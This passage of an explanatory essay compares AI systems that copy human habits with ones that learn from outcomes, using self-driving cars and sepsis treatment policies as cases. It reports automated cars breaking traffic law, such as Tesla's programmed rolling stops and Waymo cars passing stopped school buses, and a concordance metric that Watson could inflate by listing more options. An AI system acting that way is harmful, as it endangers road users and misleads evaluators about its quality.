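*Examining accident reports involving autonomous vehicles in California* found that 62 per cent of test cars' accidents between 2014 and 2017 were rear-end collisions, usually with the automated car being struck, compared with about 30 per cent for ordinary cars. This seemed to confirm the worry about braking, but the researchers warned against concluding that automated cars were twice as likely to have such a crash. They thought it more likely that the cars were avoiding other kinds of accident, which left rear-end collisions as a larger share of a smaller total.

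More recent data support that reading. In *Rise of the machines* (2026), Teoh and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body, compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in the same areas and years. Companies must report even trivial bumps involving automated cars, so the researchers read each account and kept only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Per mile, Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91 per cent less often than human drivers, and were rear-ended 40 per cent less often.

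Waymo's cars were rear-ended 40 per cent less often per mile than human-driven cars, but their rate for all crashes was 68 per cent lower. Being rear-ended therefore made up almost twice as large a share of Waymo's crashes as of human drivers' crashes (0.60/0.32 ≈ 1.9). According to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, the study included only 64 driverless Waymo crashes of all types, over about 50 million miles, so the figures for any one type are imprecise.

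Results may also vary by city. In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, Kusano and colleagues (2025) divided crashes over 56.7 million driverless miles into eleven types. ScienceBlog reports that Waymo's cars in the study were much less likely to hit others from behind, but slightly more likely to be hit from behind in Phoenix.

Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, used a method that does not require mileage, so it could include other companies. Every two-car rear-end crash has a striking car and a struck one, so human drivers as a group strike and are struck equally often. In the more serious rear-end crashes involving driverless cars, Jang found that the driverless car struck another car about once for every eight times it was struck (a ratio of 0.121, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.05 to 0.23). The IIHS figures imply a similar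 ratio (0.09/0.60 = 0.15), although the studies share much of their data.

The ratio can mislead if an automated car's own driving gets it hit more often. Abrupt braking, for example, would add to the crashes in which the car is struck and make it look better at avoiding other crashes. Jang checked how often the automated car was stationary at impact. It was stationary in 52 per cent of rear-end crashes, compared with 65 per cent for human-driven cars, so Jang found no sign of the bias. But this check can only detect cars that had stopped in unexpected places, and would miss a car that was hit while still braking hard.

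Automated cars may have more trouble with turns than human drivers do. *A matched case-control analysis of autonomous vs human-driven vehicle accidents* (Abdel-Aty and Ding, 2024) matched 2,100 accidents involving automated or driver-assisted vehicles with 35,113 involving ordinary ones. Vehicles with automated driving systems were less likely to have an accident in most matched situations, but almost twice as likely to have one while turning. However, Jang found that the share of crashes that involved a turn across another vehicle's path was 0.23 to 0.46 times as large for driverless cars as for human drivers. The studies covered different vehicles and addressed different questions, so neither result disproves the other.

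Jang's comparison ends in 2024 and the Waymo study ends in January 2025, so both cover the company's cars while they still had a reputation for timidity. On this evidence, timid driving did not get the cars rear-ended much more often than human drivers, and may have got them rear-ended less often. Delay and obstruction are therefore better reasons than rear-end crashes for making the cars bolder.

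### Tesla's rolling stop

Many drivers slow down at a stop sign without fully stopping. In October 2020, Tesla gave some users of its driver-assistance software, Full Self-Driving Beta, a setting that let the car do the same. Tesla described the setting to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US regulator of vehicle safety, in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022).

The car could pass through a junction at up to 5.6 miles per hour, but only if all of these conditions held:

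- The user had switched the feature on.
- Every road into the junction had a stop sign and a speed limit of 30 miles per hour or less.
- The car was already travelling below 5.6 miles per hour.
- The software detected no relevant moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby.
- The car had a good enough view as it approached.

Tesla's rolling-stop feature was more cautious than human drivers, who also roll through stop signs when they are distracted or cannot see well. Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries caused by the feature. But the company met NHTSA twice in January 2022 to discuss it, and decided on a recall the day after the second meeting. Tesla switched the feature off in 53,822 cars with a software update.

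The lack of known crashes is only modest evidence of safety, because only people testing an early version of the software had the feature. According to the recall report, entering the junction without a full stop "may increase the risk of collision". Even without known crashes, Tesla had deliberately programmed its cars to ignore a traffic law.

### Waymo's "confidently assertive" cars

Waymo had the opposite reputation, because its cars waited for everyone else at junctions and let other drivers in. The idea of making them drive more like people goes back to at least 2015, when Google's self-driving project, which became Waymo, was designing its cars to do so, according to Fortune (2015).

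By late 2025, people in San Francisco could easily see that Waymo's cars were driving more assertively. *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025), in the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that the cars were changing lanes in a tunnel, setting off quickly at junctions and accelerating as soon as a pedestrian had passed. Chris Ludwick, a product director at Waymo, said the company had been trying to make them "confidently assertive". He said this was necessary to expand in a busy city, because overly passive cars disrupt traffic.

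Ludwick also argued that traffic rules can conflict. A driver should not cross a double yellow line or obstruct traffic, but someone stuck behind a stopped delivery truck must do one or the other. People usually go around the truck, and Waymo's cars now do too. Briefly's *Driverless taxis are beginning to react like humans* quotes another argument for the change, that assertive drivers are more predictable because they do what other people expect.

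Critics replied that the company was giving up one of a machine's main advantages. Joe Wilkins, writing for Futurism, said that more human-like driving weakened the safety case for the cars. One San Francisco resident told Bindley that she rolls through stop signs when it is safe but does not entirely trust a Waymo to judge the risk.

Some of the reported violations are better supported than others. Two police officers in San Bruno saw a Waymo make an illegal U-turn in September 2025 and pulled it over, although California law did not then let them cite a car without a driver. The evidence for a rolling stop is much weaker, because it came from a resident whose friend told her about it, and Waymo says its cars are designed to stop fully. These incidents cannot show whether the cars broke the law more often per mile after the change.

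Both companies moved their cars closer to human driving, but Tesla openly programmed an illegal habit. Waymo says its cars respect the law and depart from a rule only when rules conflict. If Waymo's account is right, the U-turn was a mistake, and the delivery truck is the harder case.

### Stopped school buses

A more serious problem appeared at the same time. US states require drivers to stop for a school bus when its flashing red lights and extended stop sign signal that children are getting on or off. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars repeatedly stopped for such buses and then drove past them.

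Waymo explained the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software included features to avoid holding up priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. These features had caused no such trouble until an August 2025 release changed how the software predicted other road users' behavior. After that, the software could wrongly classify a car waiting for a school bus as being in the bus's way, and the car would drive on while the bus was still stopped for children.

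The first known case of a Waymo car driving around a stopped school bus occurred on 22 September. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October after media reports, according to its notice *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). Waymo updated its cars between 5 and 17 November. A week later, the NHTSA official Tanya Topka asked in an email, *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (2025), whether the company would stop operating while children travelled to and from school. Austin's school district, which had documented 19 violations, had requested this. Waymo's safety board then reviewed the problem, including how often human drivers pass school buses illegally, and decided to recall the software on 3,067 vehicles. The company knew of 12 citations and no collisions.

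Education Week (2026) reports that Austin had counted 23 violations by late January, some of them after the recall. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents, published a preliminary account of a violation on 12 January in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

An empty Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. Its software prompted a remote worker in Michigan to confirm whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past. Five human drivers also passed the bus, four of them before the Waymo moved.

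In this case the software stopped correctly, and a person's mistake made it start moving again. Copying the surrounding traffic would also have been wrong, because those drivers were passing the bus. Drivers may often break this law, but a child crossing the road relies on every one of them to stop.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened a further inquiry covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles to find out whether the recall had fixed the problem. *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that most of the incidents happened after Waymo said the update was complete. Waymo replied that it had received no school-bus citation since March (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*, 2026). That suggests an improvement, though some violations may not lead to a citation.

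### Closed lanes and police signals

Waymo's next dispute with regulators was about freeways. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) describes a car that briefly drove onto the shoulder as it tried to overtake police who were deliberately slowing the traffic. The day before, three Waymos had entered an active construction zone. The company counted eight incidents involving closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November 2026, and three more on 9 November. None caused a collision or injury.

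California's Department of Motor Vehicles restricted Waymo's permit on 11 November, calling its freeway driving "an imminent hazard to public safety". The order applied only to California, but Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that Waymo then stopped using freeways in every city.

Waymo also issued two recalls, each covering all 4,488 of its vehicles. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that one is for closed freeway lanes, for which Waymo was still working on a remedy. The other is for junctions where police direct traffic by hand, and followed a collision in which a car obeyed an officer's directions but something then briefly hid the officer from view. Waymo had finished the update for this second recall on 6 November.

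None of these reports links the freeway incidents to the more assertive driving, and a car that enters a construction zone may have failed to recognise it. The school-bus cases are more closely linked to assertive driving, because the fault came from features meant to keep the car out of other vehicles' way. Holding up traffic is usually bad driving, but the law requires it near a stopped school bus or a police roadblock.

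### How training decides which habits a car learns

If 60 per cent of recorded drivers roll through a quiet stop sign, a car that imitates them and always takes the most probable action will roll through every time, and so break the law more often than the people it copied. The developer can remove illegal examples from the data, but somebody must then decide which illegal habits to remove.

Adding a reward does not necessarily help. In *Imitation Is Not Enough*, Waymo's researchers trained a policy to increase

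expected reward + λ × log(probability of the human driver's action)

The reward penalised collisions and leaving the road. Such a reward does not penalise a rolling stop that causes no collision, so what the car does there still depends on the human examples. The main results counted failures on the road, and the formula included resemblance to people in its second term.

Apple researchers used no human driving data to train the policy in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (2025). Their simulator, Gigaflow, generated 42 years of driving experience per hour on a single machine with eight graphics processors, and the policy trained on 1.6 billion kilometres in total. They varied the reward from car to car so that the policy met both cautious and aggressive drivers.

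The policy trained by self-play in Gigaflow beat earlier systems on three driving benchmarks, including tests built from recorded human traffic, and averaged 17.5 years of simulated driving between incidents. The researchers also compared its behaviour with human driving and judged it realistic. Self-play can therefore produce fairly human-like driving without examples of human driving, but the developers still built people's expectations into the reward through penalties for such things as discomfort and running red lights.

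In *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning* (2024), Daphne Cornelisse and Eugene Vinitsky used human driving as a reference point for self-play. They first trained an imitation policy on 30 minutes of imperfect human driving, then trained cars by self-play with a small KL penalty for departing from that policy. The cars reached their goals 93 per cent of the time, left the road in 3.5 per cent of cases and collided in 3 per cent.

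Cornelisse and Vinitsky measured likeness by comparing the cars' driving with recordings of human driving. They also placed a trained car among vehicles that replayed recorded human journeys. This tests whether the car does what others expect, because the replayed vehicles move as if a person were still driving it. The test is unrealistically harsh, since a real driver would often brake or swerve if the car did something unexpected. In this test, the anchor helped most in scenes with a lot of interaction.

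Later researchers have extended both approaches. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues developed the human anchor in their 2026 study, and SPACeR replaced the small imitation policy with a much larger model of human traffic. DriveZero and the Tartu policies used no human examples. The Tartu cars ignored stop signs, which shows the risk of that approach.

A common test of realism simulates the same scene many times and records features such as speed, acceleration and distance from other vehicles. The driving policy scores well if the values recorded from the human driver are likely given the range of values in its simulations. This measures how closely the car drives like people, including their bad habits. Where most drivers roll through a stop sign, a policy that always stops could score lower. A developer who wants the car to obey the law should therefore count traffic violations separately rather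 than maximise realism alone.

### Deciding which habits to copy

A developer needs some way to decide which human habits belong in the car before choosing the data and the reward. One procedure has five steps:

1. **Describe the habit precisely.** "Passing an empty all-way stop at walking pace" is a different habit from "ignoring stop signs".
2. **Find out who relies on it.** Observe what drivers, cyclists and pedestrians do when a car does not follow the habit.
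3. **Compare the harm of following it with the harm of refusing.** Use the car's own abilities in this comparison, because it may see or react better than a person in some situations and worse in others.
4. **Check the law.** Copy a lawful habit that helps other people predict the car or get past it. Drop an illegal habit that mainly saves time. If the habit is illegal but refusing it would endanger or obstruct others, ask lawmakers or the regulator for a rule.
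5. **List the exceptions and test them.** The car should pass these tests before it uses the habit on public roads.

Self-driving cars should not copy the human habit of speeding with traffic on city streets. A car at 40 miles per hour carries 78 per cent more energy into a crash than one at 30. Drivers behind can anticipate a steady speed much more easily than sudden braking, which weakens the main argument for speeding, that a slower car might surprise them. Eric Teoh of IIHS says in Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026) that, to the institute's knowledge, Waymos don't speed. Other drivers still rear-ended them less often than they rear-ended one another.

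The case is less clear on freeways, where most of the traffic may be driving well above the limit. A driver doing 75 mph who comes up behind a car doing 65 mph has about 22 seconds to close a gap of 100 metres, plenty of time for anyone paying attention. But a constant stream of overtaking cars could create other risks. If researchers find that it does, lawmakers should decide whether to enforce the limit on everyone, raise it or allow automated cars a small margin. Until then, the car should keep to the limit and stay in the slower lanes.

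Self-driving cars should also drop the human habit of rolling through stop signs. Rolling saves the passenger a few seconds, and no other road user needs the car to do it. A driver following closely might not expect a full stop, but the sign warns of it, and the car can brake early and gently. The conditions Tesla set for its rolling stops probably made them safer than most people's. That is a reason to change the law at empty junctions, but it does not entitle a manufacturer to make the change by itself.

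A self-driving car should pass a parked delivery truck, as people do, wherever the law allows it, because waiting can block the street until the delivery is finished. If passing means crossing a double yellow line, lawmakers should specify when a driver may do so. Waymo has decided this for its own cars, but another company could decide differently, and other drivers would then not know what to expect.

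A workable rule would require a stationary obstruction and a clear view of the oncoming lane. Suppose the car needs 30 metres to get round the truck and moves at 5 metres per second. It will be on the wrong side of the road for 6 seconds, during which an oncoming car at 30 miles per hour travels about 80 metres. The car must be able to see that far beyond the point where it will return to its lane, plus a margin for error. It must also distinguish a parked truck from a queue of traffic, a police roadblock and a school bus that has stopped for children.

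## Treatment advice: copying doctors or learning from patient outcomes

Systems that recommend treatment learn mainly from medical records, which show what doctors did and what happened to their patients. Developers rely on records because they cannot use trial and error on patients, and the body is harder to simulate than traffic. A driving policy, by contrast, can crash millions of times in simulation before it controls a real car. Developers can train a treatment system to agree with the doctors, to improve patients' outcomes or to predict what patients say about their own health.

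### Agreement with doctors

IBM's Watson for Oncology learned from Memorial Sloan Kettering, a cancer hospital in New York, and sorted cancer treatments into "recommended", "for consideration" and "not recommended". Researchers usually judged it by concordance, the share of cases in which its advice matched the decision of a tumour board, a group of specialists who jointly decide each patient's treatment. *A meta-analysis of Watson for Oncology in clinical application* (Zhou, Zeng and Li, 2021) covers nine such studies with 2,463 patients.

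Concordance between Watson and doctors varied widely. *Artificial Intelligence in Decision-Making for Colorectal Cancer Treatment Strategy* reports that Watson agreed with a Shanghai tumour board in 91 per cent of 250 cases, but in only 72 per cent of those with stage II rectal cancer. A review, *Use and accuracy of decision support systems using artificial intelligence*, gives lower figures for breast cancer in China. In one study, Watson and the doctors agreed on chemotherapy in 69.4 per cent of cases, but Watson recommended the doctors' choice in only 25.1 per cent. In the other cases counted as agreement, it listed that choice as "for consideration". Under this measure, a system can raise its concordance by listing more treatments as acceptable.

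In the Shanghai study, Watson and the board disagreed about roughly 22 patients. Concordance counts every disagreement against Watson, even where its advice was better. Like any score based on an answer key written by people, it therefore can't show that Watson outperformed the board. It also can't show that the treatments they agreed on work.

The score may also depend on which doctors judge. In *Differential impact of cognitive computing augmented by real world evidence*, three breast cancer experts chose Watson's recommended option in 78.5 per cent of 223 case reviews. The expert who had worked at Memorial Sloan Kettering chose it 84 per cent of the time, compared with 75 per cent for the other two. That difference could be chance, but it would also fit with Watson having learned that hospital's habits.

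Concordance is more useful for finding cases to re-examine. In the same study, 7 of the 88 patients accounted for 59 per cent of the disagreements, and at least two experts disagreed with Watson's advice for each of them. A hospital could examine those seven cases closely and follow the patients to see which advice was right.

### Pain instead of radiologists' grades

Radiologists grade knee arthritis by the damage they can see on an X-ray. Their usual scale, the Kellgren–Lawrence grade, comes from research done decades ago on white British populations. Black patients in the United States report more knee pain than other patients with the same grade, so researchers had looked for causes outside the knee, such as stress. In 2021, a team tested another explanation, that the X-rays contain signs of painful damage that the grade leaves out.

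Researchers trained a neural network on 25,049 knee X-rays from 2,877 patients to predict the pain score the patient reported for that knee, rather than the radiologist's grade. They then tested it on 1,295 other patients and measured how much of the difference in pain between Black patients and the rest remained after adjusting for the radiologist's grade and, separately, for the network's prediction.

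| Adjustment for severity | Remaining gap in pain score | Share of gap explained |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.6 points | None |
| Radiologists' grade | 9.7 points | 9% |
| Network trained on pain | 6.1 points | 43% |

The network explained 4.7 times as much of the racial gap as the grade did, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 3.2 to 11.8. It also explained about twice as much of the gap between income groups.

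To check whether the network was detecting patients' race from the X-rays and predicting more pain for Black patients, the researchers controlled for race. Its predictions still tracked pain. When they retrained it without any Black patients, it explained 2.3 times as much of the gap as the grade did. Networks trained on equally large but more diverse data explained 4.9 times as much. Much of the improvement therefore depended on the diversity of the training data, but changing the target helped even when the data included no Black patients.

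The network explained only 16 per cent of the variation in pain between knees, against 10 per cent for the grade, and the researchers could not tell which features of the X-rays it used. They estimated that replacing the grade with the network's predictions would raise the share of Black patients' knees that might qualify for surgery from 11 to 22 per cent, but they had no evidence on whether surgery would help those additional patients.

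The pain predictions were easy to check because every X-ray came with a pain score. It is much harder to check a rule for choosing surgery, because the records don't include how a patient would have fared with a different treatment. Any system that learns from patient outcomes which treatment to recommend has this problem.

### The AI Clinician

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. Doctors treat it with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure by narrowing the blood vessels. According to *Artificial intelligence in health care*, the traditional approach is to give fluids first and add vasopressors if blood pressure stays too low, but doctors still dispute the right balance between the two. An AI system that copied doctors would reproduce this disagreement.

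Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2018), tried to learn the balance from which patients survived. They divided up to 72 hours of each patient's record into four-hour steps and described each step with 48 variables, such as blood pressure, laboratory results and age. A clustering program then grouped the steps into 750 *states*, so that patients in the same state were in a similar condition.

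At each step the system could choose one of five levels of fluid and one of five levels of vasopressor, so there were 25 possible *actions*. The *reward* came only at the end and was +100 if the patient was alive after 90 days and −100 if not.

The researchers counted how often patients in each state moved to each other state after each action. These counts gave the system a simplified model of sepsis. Starting from a random policy, the system calculated the expected reward of every action in every state, switched to the best action in each state, and repeated these steps until no switch increased the expected reward.

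The training data came from 17,083 admissions to a Boston hospital. The researchers built 500 versions of the system and chose the one that looked most reliably better than doctors on patients held back from training. They then tested it on 79,073 admissions to 128 other hospitals, where they estimated the value of the system's treatment decisions at 84.5 and of the doctors' at 56.9. Ignoring the model's small discount for later outcomes, those values correspond to about 8 and 22 deaths per 100 patients.

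The AI Clinician recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than the doctors had given. In the test data, doctors gave vasopressors 17 per cent of the time, while the AI Clinician would have given them 30 per cent of the time. The researchers reported that mortality was lowest among patients whose doses happened to match its advice.

### Judging a policy that nobody followed

None of those patients was treated by the AI Clinician. The researchers got their figure of 84.5 by off-policy evaluation, which estimates how well a new policy would do from records of what people following another policy did. The usual method, importance sampling, looks for patients whose doctors happened to act as the new policy would have, and counts them more heavily to make up for their rarity. Each patient's record gets the weight

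*w* = Π π(*a* | *s*) / *d*(*a* | *s*)

where π(*a* | *s*) is the probability that the new policy would take the recorded action *a* in state *s*, *d*(*a* | *s*) is the probability that doctors would take it, and Π means multiplying the ratios for all the decisions in the record. The estimated value is the average of *w* × *R*, where *R* is the patient's reward.

Suppose the policy always recommends a single action, and doctors choose that action 10 per cent of the time. Only one patient in 100,000 (0.1⁵) will have a record that matches the policy over five decisions. Each match multiplies the record's weight by 1/0.1, or 10, so the matching record has a weight of 100,000.

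With 79,073 records, there is a 45 per cent chance of finding no match. If exactly one patient matches, the estimated value depends on that patient's outcome. If the patient survives, the estimate is 100,000 × 100 / 79,073, or about 126, although the highest possible value is 100. If the patient dies, it is about −126.

A common correction, weighted importance sampling, divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of patients. This keeps the estimate between −100 and 100 but introduces some bias. If only one patient matches, however, the estimate is just that patient's outcome.

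The number of useful records falls rapidly as the policy departs from normal practice or the treatment gets longer. The table shows the expected number of matching records out of 79,073, assuming the same rate of agreement at every decision.

| Doctors choose the policy's action | Matches over 5 decisions | Matches over 13 decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 90% of the time | 46,692 | 20,099 |
| 50% of the time | 2,471 | 10 |
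| 10% of the time | 0.8 | Practically none |

In *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) studied sepsis patients who averaged 13 treatment decisions each. When they trained a similar policy and tested it on 3,855 patients, the records of only 25 patients, on average, counted toward the evaluation. Those patients also had unusually short stays, averaging 3.7 steps. Even for a policy that always took the doctors' most common action, only 167 patients' records could be used.

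Komorowski's team reduced the problem by evaluating a slightly softened policy, which took the recommended action 99 per cent of the time and some other action 1 per cent of the time. No record then had a weight of exactly zero, but records that disagreed with the policy still had very little weight, so softening could not supply the missing evidence.

DeepMind could test moves that humans rarely play, such as AlphaGo's move 37, by letting the program play. If a medical policy recommended a treatment that doctors chose as rarely, the patient records would include hardly anyone who had received it. A policy very different from the doctors' might be better, but it would also be the hardest to evaluate from those records.

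### The dispute over the AI Clinician

Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, pointed to an odd result in the original paper, where a policy of giving no one fluids or vasopressors scored higher than the doctors in most of the 500 versions. Gottesman and colleagues found the same problem with one of their own estimators. The no-treatment policy was scored only on patients who had received neither treatment, and the patients doctors leave untreated are less ill.

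In *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019), Komorowski and colleagues agreed with this explanation but denied that it applied to their system, which recommended more vasopressor than doctors gave. They argued that if the bias had driven its advice, the system would have recommended no treatment for most patients. This is a fair defence of the advice but a weaker defence of the score, because a method that can rank giving no treatment above doctors' decisions for a deadly disease is poor evidence that another policy is better than doctors.

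The finding that patients did best when their doses matched the advice has a similar weakness. Gottesman and colleagues plotted mortality against the difference between actual and recommended doses for their own policy, and also found that mortality was lowest where the doses matched. But the same was true for a policy that chose doses at random and for one that never treated anyone. Sicker patients receive higher doses and die more often, and most recommended doses were small, so the patients with a large gap between the two were mainly the sickest.

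Jeter and colleagues rebuilt the system, and their version advised no treatment for one patient whose blood pressure stayed below the recommended minimum for hours. Komorowski and colleagues replied that this was a single hand-picked patient and a different model. Jeter's team had used data from only 5,366 patients, all of whom had received both treatments, and had divided the data into one-hour steps instead of four-hour ones. The team had asked for the original code in October 2018, but it did not become public until January 2019.

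The example is therefore little evidence about the AI Clinician itself, but Gottesman and colleagues saw similar behaviour in policies they had trained, which tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Nearly all such patients had received aggressive treatment and many had died, so the records contained many bad results for aggressive treatment and almost none for minimal treatment. Three of the AI Clinician's developers helped write that paper.

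**Missing variables.** *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare* (2019), by many of the same researchers, warns that an estimate can be wrong if the system lacks information that doctors used. For example, a doctor may notice that a patient looks grey and confused, and give more vasopressor. If the record does not mention this, the patient will look like less ill patients who received less of the drug. Patients given more will die more often because they were more ill, but the drug will appear to have harmed them. A larger database with the same information missing would make the estimate more precise without correcting the error.

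Treatment advice can also change with how the developer summarises the recorded information. Gottesman and colleagues sorted patients into 100 states and trained a policy, then repeated the process with different random starting points for the sorting. The new policies recommended the same treatment as the original only 26 per cent of the time. With 200 states, agreement fell to 14 per cent.

A patient's blood pressure can collapse and recover within a single four-hour step. Jeter and colleagues argued that the record would then show normal average pressure alongside a vasopressor, and the system could learn to give the drug to people who did not need it. They also wanted the system to receive some reward for keeping blood pressure at a safe level, because survival after 90 days is weak evidence about any single dose.

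Komorowski and colleagues accepted that four-hour time steps were coarse but defended basing the reward on survival. Doctors can improve blood pressure or urine output in ways that make patients less likely to survive, and earlier trials had found no difference in mortality between blood pressure targets. The main argument for learning from outcomes is that a system trained to hit doctors' targets would reproduce any mistakes in them. The drawback is that a single reward at the end gives the system little to learn from.

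Komorowski and colleagues also stressed that their system was a proof of concept and "nowhere near ready" for use as a medical device. Their original paper had called for clinical trials. The disagreement was mostly about how much they could claim from their estimates before such trials.

### Staying close to what doctors do

One response to these problems is to restrict the policy to familiar treatments. The AI Clinician already ignored transitions that occurred fewer than five times in its training data. In 513 of its 750 states, it recommended an action that doctors had taken more than 5 per cent of the time. Its advice was therefore less strange than critics feared, but the policy is still hard to evaluate. At 5 per cent per decision, only one patient in 3.2 million would have received the recommended treatment at all five of five decisions.

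*Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021) describes stricter methods that allow only actions previously taken in the same state. These methods work like an anchor policy that gives untried actions zero probability, but the system can still choose among the remaining treatments based on patient outcomes. Gottesman and colleagues describe the goal as helping clinicians "mimic the best doctors at their best moments", and advise against expecting old records to identify a treatment that nobody has tried.

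They also suggest letting the policy recommend several treatments with different levels of confidence. More patient records then match at least one recommendation, which makes the evaluation more reliable. The doctor still makes the final choice.

A developer can also add safety constraints, such as a rule against withholding treatment while blood pressure is dangerously low. That rule would have blocked the advice in Jeter's example. But such rules come from current medical opinion, which the system was supposed to improve. They are easier to justify where doctors agree and the danger is immediate than where the right target is in dispute.

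### Putting the advice in front of doctors

Doctors may reject bad advice, so a system's own score does not show how it would affect patients. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, using a model that compares each patient with similar past patients and recommends the treatment with the lowest estimated risk of death. On the records of 6,928 patients, the model's policy scored significantly higher than the doctors' actual decisions. For patients with abnormal results in several organ systems, it scored slightly lower than the doctors. That difference could be due to chance, but the policy performed worse on these patients than on others by a statistically significant margin.

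The researchers then gave 228 American critical care physicians written descriptions of complex cases. A panel of five sepsis experts had rated the possible treatments in advance. Without help, the physicians chose an optimal treatment 47.1 per cent of the time. Those who saw a single recommendation did so 56.3 per cent of the time, although always following it would have led to an optimal choice only 31.8 per cent of the time. When the advice was poor, many physicians chose a treatment one step away from it, and these choices were optimal far more often than those further away.

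The improvement over unaided physicians was not statistically significant. Showing several options, or options to avoid, did not help either. The experiment suggests that doctors can get some use out of flawed advice, but it involved no patients, and it again judged a system that had learned from outcomes by agreement with doctors' expert opinion.

### When to start vasopressin

The best-known recent study addressed a much narrower question than the AI Clinician did. Patients in septic shock, the most severe form of sepsis, usually receive the vasopressor norepinephrine first. Doctors may then add vasopressin, but they disagree about when. Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, trained a policy that decided only whether to start vasopressin each hour. Its reward combined survival with short-term measures such as blood pressure and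 organ function, so the study met several of Jeter's complaints.

The researchers trained the policy on 3,608 patients from five California hospitals and tested it on records from 227 others. The policy would have recommended vasopressin for 87 per cent of the 10,217 patients in those hospitals, while doctors had given it to 31 per cent. It also recommended starting the drug at a lower dose of norepinephrine than doctors did. After adjustment for differences between patients, the odds of dying in hospital were 19 per cent lower when treatment matched the policy (odds ratio 0.81, 95 per cent confidence interval 0.73 to 0.91).

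That result was fragile. It lost statistical significance when the researchers used two-hour steps or gave every part of the reward equal weight. They also calculated that an unrecorded factor could explain the whole association if it raised both the likelihood of following the policy and the risk of death by somewhat more than 45 per cent. *ABC'S of AI*, a guide to reading such studies, describes the apparent benefit as larger than expected, since earlier trials of vasopressin and similar drugs had found at most a small and uncertain effect on mortality.

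A randomised trial has since tested earlier vasopressin, though not the learned policy. *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock* describes VASSPR, in which 13 hospitals in Utah and Idaho alternated between advising doctors to add vasopressin when the dose of other vasopressors reached the equivalent of 0.1 micrograms of norepinephrine per kilogram per minute and advising them to wait until it reached 0.4. Quotidiano Sanità's *Shock settico. Anticipare la vasopressina non migliora sopravvivenza e recupero* (2026) reports that in what appears to be this trial, with 3,959 patients in 13 US hospitals, starting earlier improved neither survival nor recovery.

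The trial used fixed thresholds, whereas the learned policy chooses the moment for each patient. That difference may matter, because simple rules for starting vasopressin did worse than the doctors in the 2025 study. But the policy would have treated 87 per cent of patients, so much of its advice amounted to giving the drug to more people, sooner. The trial makes it less likely that this would save many lives, and more likely that the lower mortality in the records had some other cause.

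No randomised trial that assigned sepsis patients to a learned treatment policy appears to have been published by late 2026. Learned policies have been used with patients elsewhere in medicine. Kalimouttou and colleagues cite clinical results for insulin advice and a trial of personalised messages about taking medication. In intensive care, new systems still rely on old records. VentPilot, a ventilator-setting policy published in October 2026, learned from patient records and specialists' preferences. Nonalgorithmic's *VentPilot’s ventilator-free days were an association. What would make them a benefit?* (2026) reports that patients whose treatment was closer to what VentPilot would have advised spent 3.1 to 5.0 more days off a ventilator, but no patient had been assigned to its advice.

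VASSPR is a practical model for such a trial. Hospitals could alternate between periods with and without a policy's advice, leave the final decision to doctors and compare how many patients survive. Unlike off-policy evaluation, this would work even if the policy recommended treatments that doctors had rarely chosen, although researchers would first need good reason to think those treatments were safe.

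## Setting the safety bar for self-driving cars

Before a driverless car carries passengers, a company or regulator has to decide how safe it must be. Nearly every proposal treats human driving as a floor. The proposals differ on which drivers to compare the car with, and on whether it must match them or beat them by some margin.

The lowest bar is the average crash rate of human drivers. That average includes people who were drunk, exhausted or texting, so a car can beat it and still drive worse than most people do when sober. Suppose impaired or distracted people do 10 per cent of all driving and have 10 crashes per million miles, while everyone else has 1. The average is then 1.9 (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 10). A car with 1.5 crashes per million miles would crash 21 per cent less often than the average driver, but 50 per cent more often than an attentive one.

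One alternative is to compare the car with a sober, attentive driver. Another is to compare it with the careful and competent driver described in the UN and British rules, who also anticipates hazards and slows down for them. Regulators could also keep the average driver as the benchmark but require the car to be several times safer.

### Waymo's model of an attentive driver

*Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) describes how Waymo tests its software against a simulated driver called NIEON, short for "non-impaired, eyes on conflict". The tests put the software in situations where another road user creates the danger. Waymo checks whether the software avoids collisions, especially those that injure someone, as well as NIEON would.

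The result depends heavily on how fast NIEON reacts. People have no single reaction time, because some dangers are obvious at once and others emerge slowly. A child who runs into the road is an immediate emergency, while a car drifting out of its lane may take a couple of seconds to look like one. Waymo's researchers call this interval the ramp-up time. They studied people who had their eyes on the road when a conflict began, and fitted a straight line to their reactions:

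response time = *a* + *b* × ramp-up time

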